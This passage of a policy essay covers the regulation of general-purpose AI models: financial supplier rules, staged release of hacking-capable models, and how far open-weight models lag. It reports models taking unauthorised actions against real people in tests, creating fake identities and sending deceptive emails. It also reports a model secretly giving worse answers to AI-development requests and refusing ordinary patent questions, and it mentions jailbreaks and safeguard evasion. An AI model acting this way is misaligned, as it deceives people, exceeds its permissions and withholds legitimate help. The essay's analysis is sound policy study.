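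One answer is to make the provider hand over the model, as Engler, then a fellow at the Brookings Institution, proposed during the negotiations over the AI Act. *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move* (Engler, 2022) argues that a provider can improve its model in general but can never guarantee that it will be accurate and unbiased in someone else's product, so the company using the model to make decisions should have everything it needs to examine it. Under the proposal, a provider that wanted to sell its model for use in hiring, medicine, education, financial services or the EU's other high-risk categories would have to transfer the model itself, along with documentation of the data and the training process.

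A business that had its own copy of the model could test it inside the finished product as often as it liked. It could use other AI models to look for weaknesses, cut away parts of the model, or alter it in almost any way. Engler thought API access was perhaps the worst arrangement for this. It limits customers to the changes the provider allows, and charging them by the amount of data they send discourages extensive testing. Engler argued that a business with the model and its documentation could take full responsibility for the results, so a regulator would have only one company to deal with.

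Under the proposal, providers would lose some control over their most valuable property, and each copy they transferred would be another that thieves could steal. As with an open-weight model, they could no longer correct a fault for every customer at once. Engler also conceded that the plan would not address deepfakes, harassment and other misuse, and would probably make them slightly worse.

Most businesses would probably also learn little from having the model itself. Its parameters are numbers, and a lender's compliance team could study them at length without finding out why one town gets harsher summaries. The lender would gain more from unlimited testing of a version that nobody can change without its knowledge. A provider could offer much of that through an API, with a fixed version and low-cost access for testing. A business that wants to hold its model can already choose an open-weight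 one. The final AI Act adopted the milder part of Engler's proposal by requiring providers to give downstream businesses information about a model, but not the model itself.

### Financial rules that reach suppliers

Financial regulators take another approach and use a business's contracts to oversee its suppliers. Banks relied on other companies' computers long before they used language models, and many relied on the same few suppliers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, makes banks, insurers and other financial firms responsible for risks from their technology suppliers. Each firm must keep a register of its contracts for technology services. If a service supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the firm and its supervisor rights to inspect and audit the supplier, and the firm must have a plan for leaving that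 supplier.

A bank that uses a model to assess loans might therefore have to obtain audit rights from the model provider or the cloud company hosting it. If the provider refused, the bank would need to find another one. A small bank that could never have negotiated these rights alone can point out that the law requires them.

DORA also lets the EU's three financial supervisory authorities designate a supplier as critical and oversee it directly. They consider, among other things, how many financial firms depend on the supplier and how easily those firms could replace it. The authorities can then demand information, inspect the supplier's premises and recommend changes. They can fine a supplier that refuses to cooperate with requests for information or inspections, but they can't order it to follow a recommendation. As a last resort, national supervisors can make financial firms suspend or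 end their use of the service.

The authorities published their first list of critical suppliers in November 2025. Its 19 companies included Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but none whose main business is developing general-purpose models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Google does develop its own models, and all three cloud companies sell access to models. A bank that buys access through one of them may therefore be dealing with a supplier that European supervisors already oversee, even if the model's developer is not on the list.

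The UK has a similar scheme for "critical third parties", whose rules took effect in January 2025. The Treasury can designate a supplier if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England and the two main financial regulators can then set rules for the supplier's services to financial firms, gather information and give directions. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not yet designated any suppliers and pressed it to use the power for AI and cloud providers.

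Both schemes exist mainly to keep financial services running through outages and cyberattacks. They are well suited to an API outage that stops a bank's loan department from working, but less suited to a model that stays available and gives wrong answers. A supervisor could use a bank's audit rights to ask how a provider tests new versions, but neither scheme sets a standard for a model's answers about overdraft fees. Neither helps businesses outside finance, such as recruiters and retailers.

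### The EU's postponed rules for high-risk uses

The AI Act was supposed to bring use-based criteria to many more industries. Its rules for high-risk systems cover listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring, and pricing life and health insurance. The company that supplies such a system must manage its risks, make it suitably accurate, ensure that it keeps logs, and design it so that people can oversee it. The business using the system must assign competent people to oversee it and must monitor its performance. These duties would apply to a recruiter's screening tool whether it ran on a general-purpose model or on a machine-learning method from the 1990s.

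EU lawmakers have postponed these rules from August 2026 to December 2027 for the listed uses. For products that already fall under EU safety law, such as lifts, and use AI as a safety component, they have postponed the rules by a year, to August 2028.

Until then, a recruiter in the EU can use a model to rank candidates without meeting the Act's requirements for accuracy or human oversight. Discrimination law still applies, as does data protection law, which restricts fully automated decisions about people. But a rejected candidate who suspects the software will find it harder to prove anything if nobody had to keep logs. The delay may also have a longer effect, because outside the public sector, a system already on the market when the rules begin has to comply only if its design later changes significantly.

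The duties on model providers have stayed on schedule, so for at least another year the EU will have rules for the models without most of the matching rules for their uses. This is nearly the reverse of what Wang and colleagues recommend. Even once those rules apply, some common uses will fall outside the high-risk category. It includes assessing whether someone is creditworthy but not answering their complaints, so if a bank's AI assistant gives a customer the wrong deadline, the customer will still depend on the bank's ordinary supervisor or the ombudsman.

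## The case for controlling who gets access, and when

By the time the EU's rules for high-risk uses apply, recruiters and lenders will have been using general-purpose models for years. Supporters of access controls think rules usually come after adoption, and they want the rules to come first. A provider can refuse a customer or ask for proof of identity far more easily before businesses depend on a model than afterward. Supporters therefore want providers to release the most capable models in stages, identify their customers, and limit the riskiest abilities to vetted users.

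### Structured access

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) observed that a trained model is both a file people can copy and a tool people can use. Developers who worried about misuse had mostly asked which information to publish. Shevlane thought this could never work well, because withholding information either stops people from using the model at all or leaves them able to use it for anything. For example, Microsoft researchers published DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive, without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, but users could find substitutes online.

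Under structured access, the developer lets people use a model without handing over the model itself. The developer limits who may use it, for what and how often, and prevents users from altering or copying it, since anyone who could do that could remove the other limits. An API suits this arrangement because the developer can monitor requests, close an account, or withdraw an ability that turns out to be dangerous.

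The developer can also make rules about customers where changing the model would be clumsy. Shevlane points out that a developer that doesn't want its model used for medical diagnosis could refuse customers who want to diagnose patients, rather than remove medicine from the training data. Laboratories that print DNA to order already do something similar when they screen orders for material that could go into a weapon.

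Shevlane's main example was OpenAI's original API, for which the company reviewed each application. OpenAI has since dropped that review, which raises the question of whether a provider can know its customers once it has very many.

### Checking a few large buyers or millions of accounts

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of any customer who buys enough computing power to train a frontier model, much as banks must verify their customers. The US government would set the threshold, perhaps at the number of operations used to train GPT-4. Cloud companies bill by the hour for each chip, so they could work out a customer's total computing use without looking at its data.

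As a customer approached the threshold, the cloud company would identify the business and the people who own or control it, check their details against government registries, and ask in general terms what the computing power was for. It would report high-risk customers to the government and might have to refuse some of them. A cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, whereas a government can't get chips back once it has let a company export them.

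Checking customers looks manageable mainly because so few would be covered. GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million to train, and a company that can spend that much can also handle the paperwork. In banking, where the same kind of check covers almost everyone, US financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022, according to figures that Egan and Heim cite. Some of their customers split up cash deposits to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold. An AI developer could likewise divide its training between several cloud companies, and antitrust law might restrict how much those companies can tell each other.

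Egan and Heim left out the computing power used to run finished models, which is what API customers buy. A compute threshold would help little there, because someone trying to break into one hospital's network may send fewer requests than a shop that writes greetings cards. A criminal who loses an account can open a new one or use a stolen identity. When a bank's customers talk to its assistant, the model provider may see only the bank's account.

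Criminals are also hard to identify because they make up such a small share of customers. Suppose a provider has two million accounts, of which 200 belong to criminals, and its check catches 90% of the criminals while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It would flag 180 criminals and about 20,000 innocent customers, so staff would have to investigate more than 100 accounts for each criminal they found.

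A provider can avoid most of that work by verifying only the customers who want the riskiest abilities and selling everyone else a version with those abilities blocked. Anthropic adopted this arrangement in 2026.

### Mythos for vetted users, Fable for everyone else

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not make it generally available. The model was unusually good at finding software flaws, which helps both people who fix them and people who exploit them. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic wanted to give these organisations a head start on attackers, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

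In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the software developer Willison (2026) accepted that the industry needed time to prepare. However, outsiders reportedly gained access to the restricted model that same month (Fortune, 2026).

Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing on 2 June. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. It wrote that general release would need highly robust safeguards, which it had not yet built. As far as it knew, no other developer had built them either.

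One week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. But software screens requests to Fable 5 and passes some to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. These include some about hacking, biology and chemistry, and some that look like distillation, which means training another model on Fable 5's answers. Organisations that already had the preview could move to Mythos 5, for which Anthropic lifted some of the safeguards.

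An attacker whose request goes to Opus 4.8 still gets some help. In a test of writing code that exploits software flaws, Opus 4.8 averaged 5 points out of 16 and Mythos Preview averaged nearly 10, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic’s new model is Mythos on a leash*.

A US order took both models offline in June. Access widened again after the summer, once the US had lifted the order. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company opened a verification programme in October with three levels of access for security professionals. API customers and large organisations can apply for any level, while people on individual and team subscriptions can apply for only one, according to Anthropic's help pages.

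The newest restricted model, Mythos 5.2, is the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2. Vetted security teams and life scientists can apply for it through separate programmes, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. By default, they must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days to look for misuse. Between April and October, Anthropic went from choosing about 50 partners to running an application process.

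### The US government's preview and GPT-5.6

The US government began its own version of staged release on 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directed officials to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", which are models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials and using classified tests.

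A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners". The order therefore puts the preview ahead of even a limited launch, although some press accounts describe it as 30 days before public release. The developer and the government then choose the trusted partners together. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, but officials shortened the period after companies complained of delays, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. The order also states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance for releasing a model.

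OpenAI had a new model ready before officials had finished the framework. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies, each with the government's approval, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI had been showing officials the model for a month and thought it might have to stagger the release, but it had not expected them to approve customers one by one. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026).

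The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The public launch followed on 9 July, 13 days after the limited one. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes this as a green light from the administration. A White House official disputed that, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

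Officials completed the White House's AI framework in early August but did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). It reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition, according to a person familiar with the briefing cited in Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026). Developers are to submit a version close to the one they will launch, and their own employees would have limited access to it during the review. The White House had still not released the framework as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

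### What has to happen during a stage

Even a delay with no test attached can do some good. The Mythos partners used theirs to look for flaws in software that millions of people rely on. But for a delay to count as oversight, someone has to measure something while it lasts, and a bad result has to be able to stop the next stage. The acne pilot in Utah meets that standard, because Nolla can't move to the next stage until it meets its targets and the state agrees.

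The Mythos preview did not come as close. Its best-known result, the 10,000 flaws, shows how useful the model was, but it is little help in judging whether the model was safe to release more widely. Anthropic wrote that the bottleneck had moved to verifying, disclosing and patching flaws. The share of serious flaws that partners had repaired would have been a better guide to when the public was ready, but Anthropic did not make wider release depend on it.

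Anthropic tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch and reported that neither its own testers nor outside ones had found a "universal" jailbreak. Within days, a more limited jailbreak had become the basis for the June order. The months of restricted use were very unlikely to reveal it, because the vetted partners were looking for bugs in their own code, had little reason to attack the filters, and were using a different product from the one the public would get. A preview for trusted users can show what a model is capable of, but it doesn't test the safeguards unless some of those users are trying to break them.

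OpenAI delayed the general launch of GPT-5.6 while government experts tested it, but outsiders don't know what result would have extended the delay. If the White House official's account is right, no result could have extended it without OpenAI's consent. The public may not learn much from later reviews either, because administration officials told the testing centre to pause its public reports, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

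A short preview can also miss things. In July, the month GPT-5.6 became public, the UK's AI Security Institute tested its flagship version, Sol, along with Mythos 5. Nolan reports that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, such as creating fake identities on the software site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have met the same conditions. Still, its researchers did not fully understand why the models had gone after real targets instead of staying within the test environment. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the US review may be too short to catch some risks, and that developers can decline to take part.

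A stopping rule does not have to reveal any secret tests. For example, access to a model might expand from 200 vetted organisations to 2,000 only after independent testers had spent 1,000 hours attacking its safeguards without a serious success, and the first 200 organisations had fixed 80% of the worst flaws they found. The US framework may contain such a rule, but outsiders cannot check.

### Secret lists, large incumbents and lost uses

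According to the law firm Steptoe, OpenAI did not publish the list of companies that first received GPT-5.6, and other companies had no way to apply. Steptoe quotes the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who objected to "ad hoc opaque politicized decisions" about who gets the best models. The Cato Institute (2026) made a similar complaint about the framework, whose criteria and trusted partners will not be made public.

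There are decent reasons for some secrecy. A public list of companies with access to a powerful hacking tool would interest thieves, and a developer that knew the exact tests could train its model to do well on them. The government could withhold the names and test questions and still publish the qualifications for joining. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that the US standards agency, NIST, do this. It also criticises the NSA director's dual role in setting the standard and deciding which models meet it. It recommends using federally funded research centres, which take no money from AI developers, as independent assessors. That would take time and money, but it would address most of the complaint while keeping staged release.

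Staged release also tends to favour large companies. Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft were among the first to get Mythos Preview, while a start-up selling a competing security product was unlikely to be included. Anthropic defends this by saying it chose partners whose software many others rely on. It estimates that a major attack on most of the organisations it added in June could affect more than 100 million people. When the Linux Foundation repairs a flaw, a small business that runs Linux benefits without access to the model. Anthropic later promised $35 million in credits for open-source security work, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

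Smaller AI developers have a different worry. Nolan reports that the framework seems to leave out open-weight models, which spares their developers a review but may lead customers to prefer "government-approved" closed ones.

Shevlane anticipated the charge that structured access concentrates power in AI companies. He replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access, just as governments forbid shops to sell alcohol to children. He also argued that giving everyone a technology doesn't necessarily spread power evenly, since an employee can't use workplace surveillance software on the boss even if it is freely available.

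That is a fair answer to people who expect open release to make everyone equal, but it doesn't address a provider that restricts its own competitors. At launch, Fable 5 secretly gave worse answers to requests about building highly capable AI. After an outcry, Anthropic changed it to refuse such requests openly or pass them to a weaker model, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. The article still called the limit unfair to developers who might compete with Anthropic. Whatever Anthropic's motives, a company in that position has a conflict of interest, which is a good reason to let someone else write the rules.

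Harm to defenders and researchers is harder to avoid. OpenAI complained that the approval process for GPT-5.6 kept "the best tools" from people who needed them, including those who defend computer networks. In June, when about 200 organisations had Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need advanced cyber tools. Fable models also blocked professional questions about biology and drug development, according to Anthropic's announcement of support for scientists. Steptoe's columnist found that Fable 5 refused to answer even ordinary patent questions when the patents covered medicines.

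Rerouting reduces this problem, since a biologist whose question triggers the filter can still get an answer from the weaker model. The verification programmes help too, although a volunteer who maintains a small piece of widely used software may not have the time or paperwork to apply. Supporters of staged release can reasonably reply that a few months of inconvenience is worth it to repair hospitals' software before attackers get the same tools. But this argument no longer holds once attackers can get a comparable model elsewhere. In June 2026, Anthropic estimated that this would happen between December 2026 and June 2027.

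## The case that wide access has already outrun oversight

Attackers could get a model comparable to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview sooner than the company had estimated. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that such models "have now arrived". Their example was GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that can build complete software attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could in April.

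Some people conclude from cases like this that regulators have already lost control of general-purpose models. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a similar problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A government can easily change the course of a new technology but doesn't yet know which harms to prevent. By the time the harms are obvious, people have organised their lives and businesses around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of Collingridge's examples was the car. In the early 1900s, a British royal commission thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. Governments now know far more about cars, but many people live in suburbs where it is hard to manage without one.

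General-purpose models fit this pattern fairly well. When OpenAI reviewed every application built on GPT-3, it could have imposed almost any condition on its customers, but it had little idea which uses would turn out badly. Regulators today have much more evidence, but a restriction would also disrupt many more businesses.

Collingridge advised preferring technologies that people can still correct after discovering a mistake. A hosted model fits this advice because its provider can change it for every customer. An open-weight model doesn't, and sceptics think this makes AI harder to control than cars, since a government that wants safer cars can at least find the carmakers. Even if every provider of hosted models refused to help with hacking, people who had downloaded GLM-5.3 could keep using it.

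A Lawfare column predicts that people will run models as capable as Mythos 5 on their own machines, and calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It argues that governments should focus less on guardrails and export bans and more on securing their own and companies' computers.

### The efficiency shock

Many proposals for governing AI rely on regulating computing power. Only a few companies could afford enough of it to train the best models, and most customers had to reach those models through a few cloud providers, so regulators knew which companies to watch. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarises Alexander's argument that an "efficiency shock" has made this approach partly obsolete, because highly capable open-weight models can run in too many places for a few cloud companies to control access to them.

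The computing power needed to train a model to a given level of capability can fall sharply within months. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150 on an index that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released less than six months later, scores 148, and the margins of error on the two scores overlap. Epoch AI estimates that training took 6.6 × 10^25 operations for GPT-5 and about 5.8 × 10^24 for Kimi K2.5, less than a tenth as many. It labels the GPT-5 estimate speculative, but even if that estimate were three times too high, Kimi K2.5 would have needed only about a quarter of the computing power. Kimi K2.5's training also used fewer than the 10^25 operations at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

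Running a finished model has become cheaper too. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites an estimate that the cost of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, by August 2025 models that fit on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year earlier or less.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) foresaw much of this and offered a reply. Greater efficiency makes any given level of ability cheaper to reach, so regulators gradually lose control of that level. But the leading developers benefit from the same efficiency and have more computing power to apply it to. As long as extra computing power keeps producing better models, a few companies will probably make the best ones, and regulators can still find those companies.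 The strength of this reply depends on how far ahead those companies are.

### How far behind open-weight models are

By most measures of general ability, the best open-weight model is a few months behind the best hosted one. Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months in October 2025 and at four months for the first part of 2026. It says the gap is similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

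*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind hosted ones. On 3 December, the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a hosted model had first reached its score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the parameters on 4 November. It grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better open-weight model, so an estimate depends partly on its date, which may explain some of the apparent change from year to year. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, which suggests that open-weight developers have kept pace for two years without clearly catching up.

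The measured lag of open models also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months where the questions are public and eight to ten months where they are private. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, so the longer lag may be closer to what a business would notice in its own work.

Estimates of the gap between open-weight and hosted models are somewhat longer for hacking, which worries governments most at the moment. The UK's AI Security Institute tested two open-weight models for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best hosted models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model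 almost seven months older. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025, so open-weight models seem to have gained ground in hacking. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results are better for comparing models than for predicting how a real attack would go.

CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre, reached similar conclusions about GLM-5.2. It found that the model's hacking ability matched that of a hosted model from four months earlier, while its overall ability matched that of a model from six months earlier. The other estimates would suggest the opposite pattern. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that lag for its successor, GLM-5.3.

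These lags are short enough to affect commercial decisions. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese open-weight model that drew wide attention in January 2025. They think GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and other tasks that businesses pay Anthropic for. A business that finds a provider's conditions too strict can therefore switch to an open-weight model that is a few months behind. This limits how much a regulator can demand of providers before some of their customers leave.

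Z.ai tried a staged release of its own. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that on 14 August the company delayed publishing GLM-5.3's parameters by two weeks to strengthen the model's security controls, and gave selected security partners access in the meantime. The controls don't seem to have worked well. In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never got past those of Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and so has an interest in that comparison. But the British institute, which had no commercial stake, had also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of earlier open-weight models.

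### Distillation

A developer can acquire some of a stronger model's abilities by distillation, which means sending the stronger model many questions and training its own model on the answers. Ansari's earlier paper, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), lists distillation among the ways to get comparable abilities with substantially less computing power. The new model may not have the stronger model's safeguards, because the developer chooses which answers to train on.

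A provider gives away a little of its model's ability with every answer it sells, even if it guards the parameters perfectly. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

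People disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. Reuters reported in November, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, that Washington considers it the main reason, according to one US official. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

This disagreement matters because distillation requires continued access to the stronger model. If the official is right, American providers could lengthen the lag by choosing and watching their customers more carefully, and the sceptic has underestimated the providers. But GLM-5.3 suggests that this would have a limited effect. According to Axios, Z.ai trained it to find software flaws by having it practise in controlled environments, which doesn't require answers from another company's model. GLM-5.3 was also catching up with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered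 only to vetted organisations.

### Resale through clouds and other companies

Sceptics can also point to the many companies between a provider and the people who use its model. Besides cloud platforms, these include specialist hosts such as Fireworks and Together, which run open-weight models for their customers, and downstream businesses, whose thousands of users may look to the provider like one large account.

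Each intermediary can also apply different controls. In Ansari's comparison of large vendors, Amazon sells a filter that customers configure, and Anthropic filters requests on its own servers. OpenAI offers a free checking service, but the customer's software has to call it. Google lets customers set a threshold for each category of harm. A law that required only "output filtering" would mean something different at each company, and a customer who wanted weak filtering could look for a vendor that offered it.

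OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, both available for download and through Microsoft's cloud. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that the US government can run them on isolated classified systems without dealing with OpenAI or negotiating a usage policy. Anyone else with suitable hardware can also run them without OpenAI's involvement.

Resale weakens the sceptic's case in one way, though. Businesses that don't want to buy expensive hardware will keep renting it, and a host can close a customer's account even when the model is open-weight. A government could require hosts to act on misuse, which would recover some of the control that the developer gave up. This requirement wouldn't reach people who run models on their own machines, and they probably include many of the people the government would most like to find.

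### Whether restriction only moves the risk

A government might instead try to stop companies from publishing their models' parameters. Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Banning American developers from releasing open-weight models would not have removed the strongest ones, which come from Chinese developers. *Red Lines* (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release capable open-weight models, and Raschka's figures put the best of these models about three months ahead of the best American one.

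Gomes argues that restriction can even weaken oversight. Few countries have the hardware to train leading models. If they can't download one either, their businesses and public agencies must depend on a few foreign clouds, turn to providers that Western regulators can't reach, or use AI without telling anyone. In each case, activity moves beyond the reach of auditors. Gomes calls this the open-weight paradox.

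The evidence that people would evade a ban on AI models is suggestive, but much of it concerns other restrictions. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips past US export controls, which shows that some buyers will evade a ban on chips. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% knew or suspected that employees were using AI tools their organisation had prohibited. But those employees were defying an employer rather than a regulator, and typically only had to open a website. Neither figure measures how many people would take the trouble to find and run a banned model, or how many would settle for a monitored one.

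Gomes accepts that last possibility and expects a government to see more activity if it pairs restrictions with subsidised access to monitored clouds, but prefers to leave the parameters open and put the controls in the chips. Inspectors could get proof from a chip of what it was running, and governments could cap large jobs on chips that offered no such proof. An international body with a role like the International Atomic Energy Agency's would oversee the system. This would address the sceptic's objection more directly than rules for providers, because even a downloaded model has to run on chips. But the chips people already own lack these features, and rival governments would have to agree on who inspects whom.

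### Ansari's twenty mechanisms

Ansari's list of 20 mechanisms for governing models in use is the most systematic check on the sceptical view. Six monitor what a model is doing, for example by counting the text each customer sends or identifying the account behind a request. Seven verify that such records are true, for example with a cryptographic signature on each action an AI agent takes. The remaining seven enforce limits, for example through filters, caps on the number of requests, and customer suspensions.

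Ansari gives each mechanism one of four readiness ratings. "Currently deployable" means a major provider already has the underlying technology in commercial use. "Near-term" means the technology exists but needs roughly two or three years of integration or scaling up. "Requires R&D" means important parts are missing and may take five to ten years. "Speculative" means the mechanism exists only as an idea. Ansari rates 15 of the 20 mechanisms as currently deployable, two as near-term, two as requiring R&D and one as speculative.

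The top rating sets a fairly low bar. Reporting the results of evaluations counts as deployable because vendors sell tools for it, although none of them offers results that an outsider could trust without trusting the company that ran the test. A regulator who demanded a technology with this rating could expect to get it soon, but it might not stop anyone. Ansari assesses that separately by asking how each mechanism would fare against 12 kinds of adversary, which combine three levels of capability with four roles: the model's developer, the operator who runs it, a user, and someone who fine-tunes it.

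Thirteen of the 20 mechanisms are adequate against a user with few resources, six against a moderately capable user and three against a highly capable one. None is adequate against a state that operates a model itself; three are partly effective and 17 are inadequate. Most of the mechanisms are part of a provider's platform, but a state can run the model on its own servers, switch off the filters and keep no logs. This largely explains the result, which would hold even if providers considerably improved the mechanisms.

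For the same reason, regulators should worry about people with far fewer resources than a state. Ansari rates all seven enforcement mechanisms as adequate against a low-capability operator, but bases the ratings on commercial providers and treats private use of open-weight models as a gap in coverage, without rating it separately. A hobbyist who runs GLM-5.3 at home can avoid a commercial platform's filters and account checks as easily as a state can.

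Ansari assigned all the ratings, and a second person independently repeated seven of the readiness ratings, chosen at random. They agreed on five. The usual measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.74, which counts as substantial, when near misses received partial credit, and 0.53 when they received none.

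With seven items, one more disagreement could have changed either figure noticeably. The second rater was stricter in both disagreements, and if those two ratings had stood, 13 mechanisms would count as currently deployable. The check covered only readiness, so the 240 judgements about adversaries, including the result on states, rest on Ansari's assessment alone.

### What a lead of some months is worth

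Sceptics of oversight are right about attackers who want an ability that an open-weight model already has, because no order to a provider can take that ability back. Such abilities can be dangerous. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief* a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on a popular browser for about $1,000 each.

For these abilities, governments have little choice but to strengthen defences, and open-weight models can help with that. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that a hospital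 can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

When only hosted models have an ability, regulators still have something to control during the months before open-weight models catch up. The British institute treats this lag as time to prepare. How much the lag helps depends on how long the preparation takes. A software company that can fix a flaw and update its customers in six weeks benefits a great deal from a five-month lag. A hospital that needs a year to replace old equipment will still be using that equipment when the open-weight equivalent arrives. A rule that put hospitals among the first to receive the hosted model would help the hospital more than another month's delay for everyone else.

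A provider also renews the lead whenever it finishes a better model. While only one or two companies have that model, regulators can test it, require safeguards or narrow its release. The test results also indicate roughly what anyone may be able to download about half a year later. If a test found that a new model gave a novice real help in making a biological weapon, half a year's warning would be useful even if nobody could extend it. Raschka notes that developers may reach these scores with private models first, so they may have more time than the published lags suggest. But if an authority takes eight months to decide what to do about a model, people will often be able to download one with similar capabilities before it decides.

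The sceptical case is weakest for routine failures by ordinary businesses. If a bank's AI assistant gives customers the wrong deadline for a complaint, the bank can't disappear, and its supervisor can order it to correct the assistant whichever model it uses. If the bank moved to an open-weight model on its own servers to escape a provider's conditions, the supervisor would have more to inspect than before.

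## Whether regulators can set criteria and measure against them

An inspector needs a standard to judge a model against. A regulator can make that standard a legal duty and penalise companies that don't meet it, or use it only to decide which models to inspect more closely. A crude measure may be good enough for choosing what to inspect, since a company selected by mistake only faces an unnecessary review. A company facing a fine can fairly ask for a more accurate measure.

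### Training compute

Several laws classify models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, though its provider can contest this. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in 2025, but California and New York have since adopted the same threshold.

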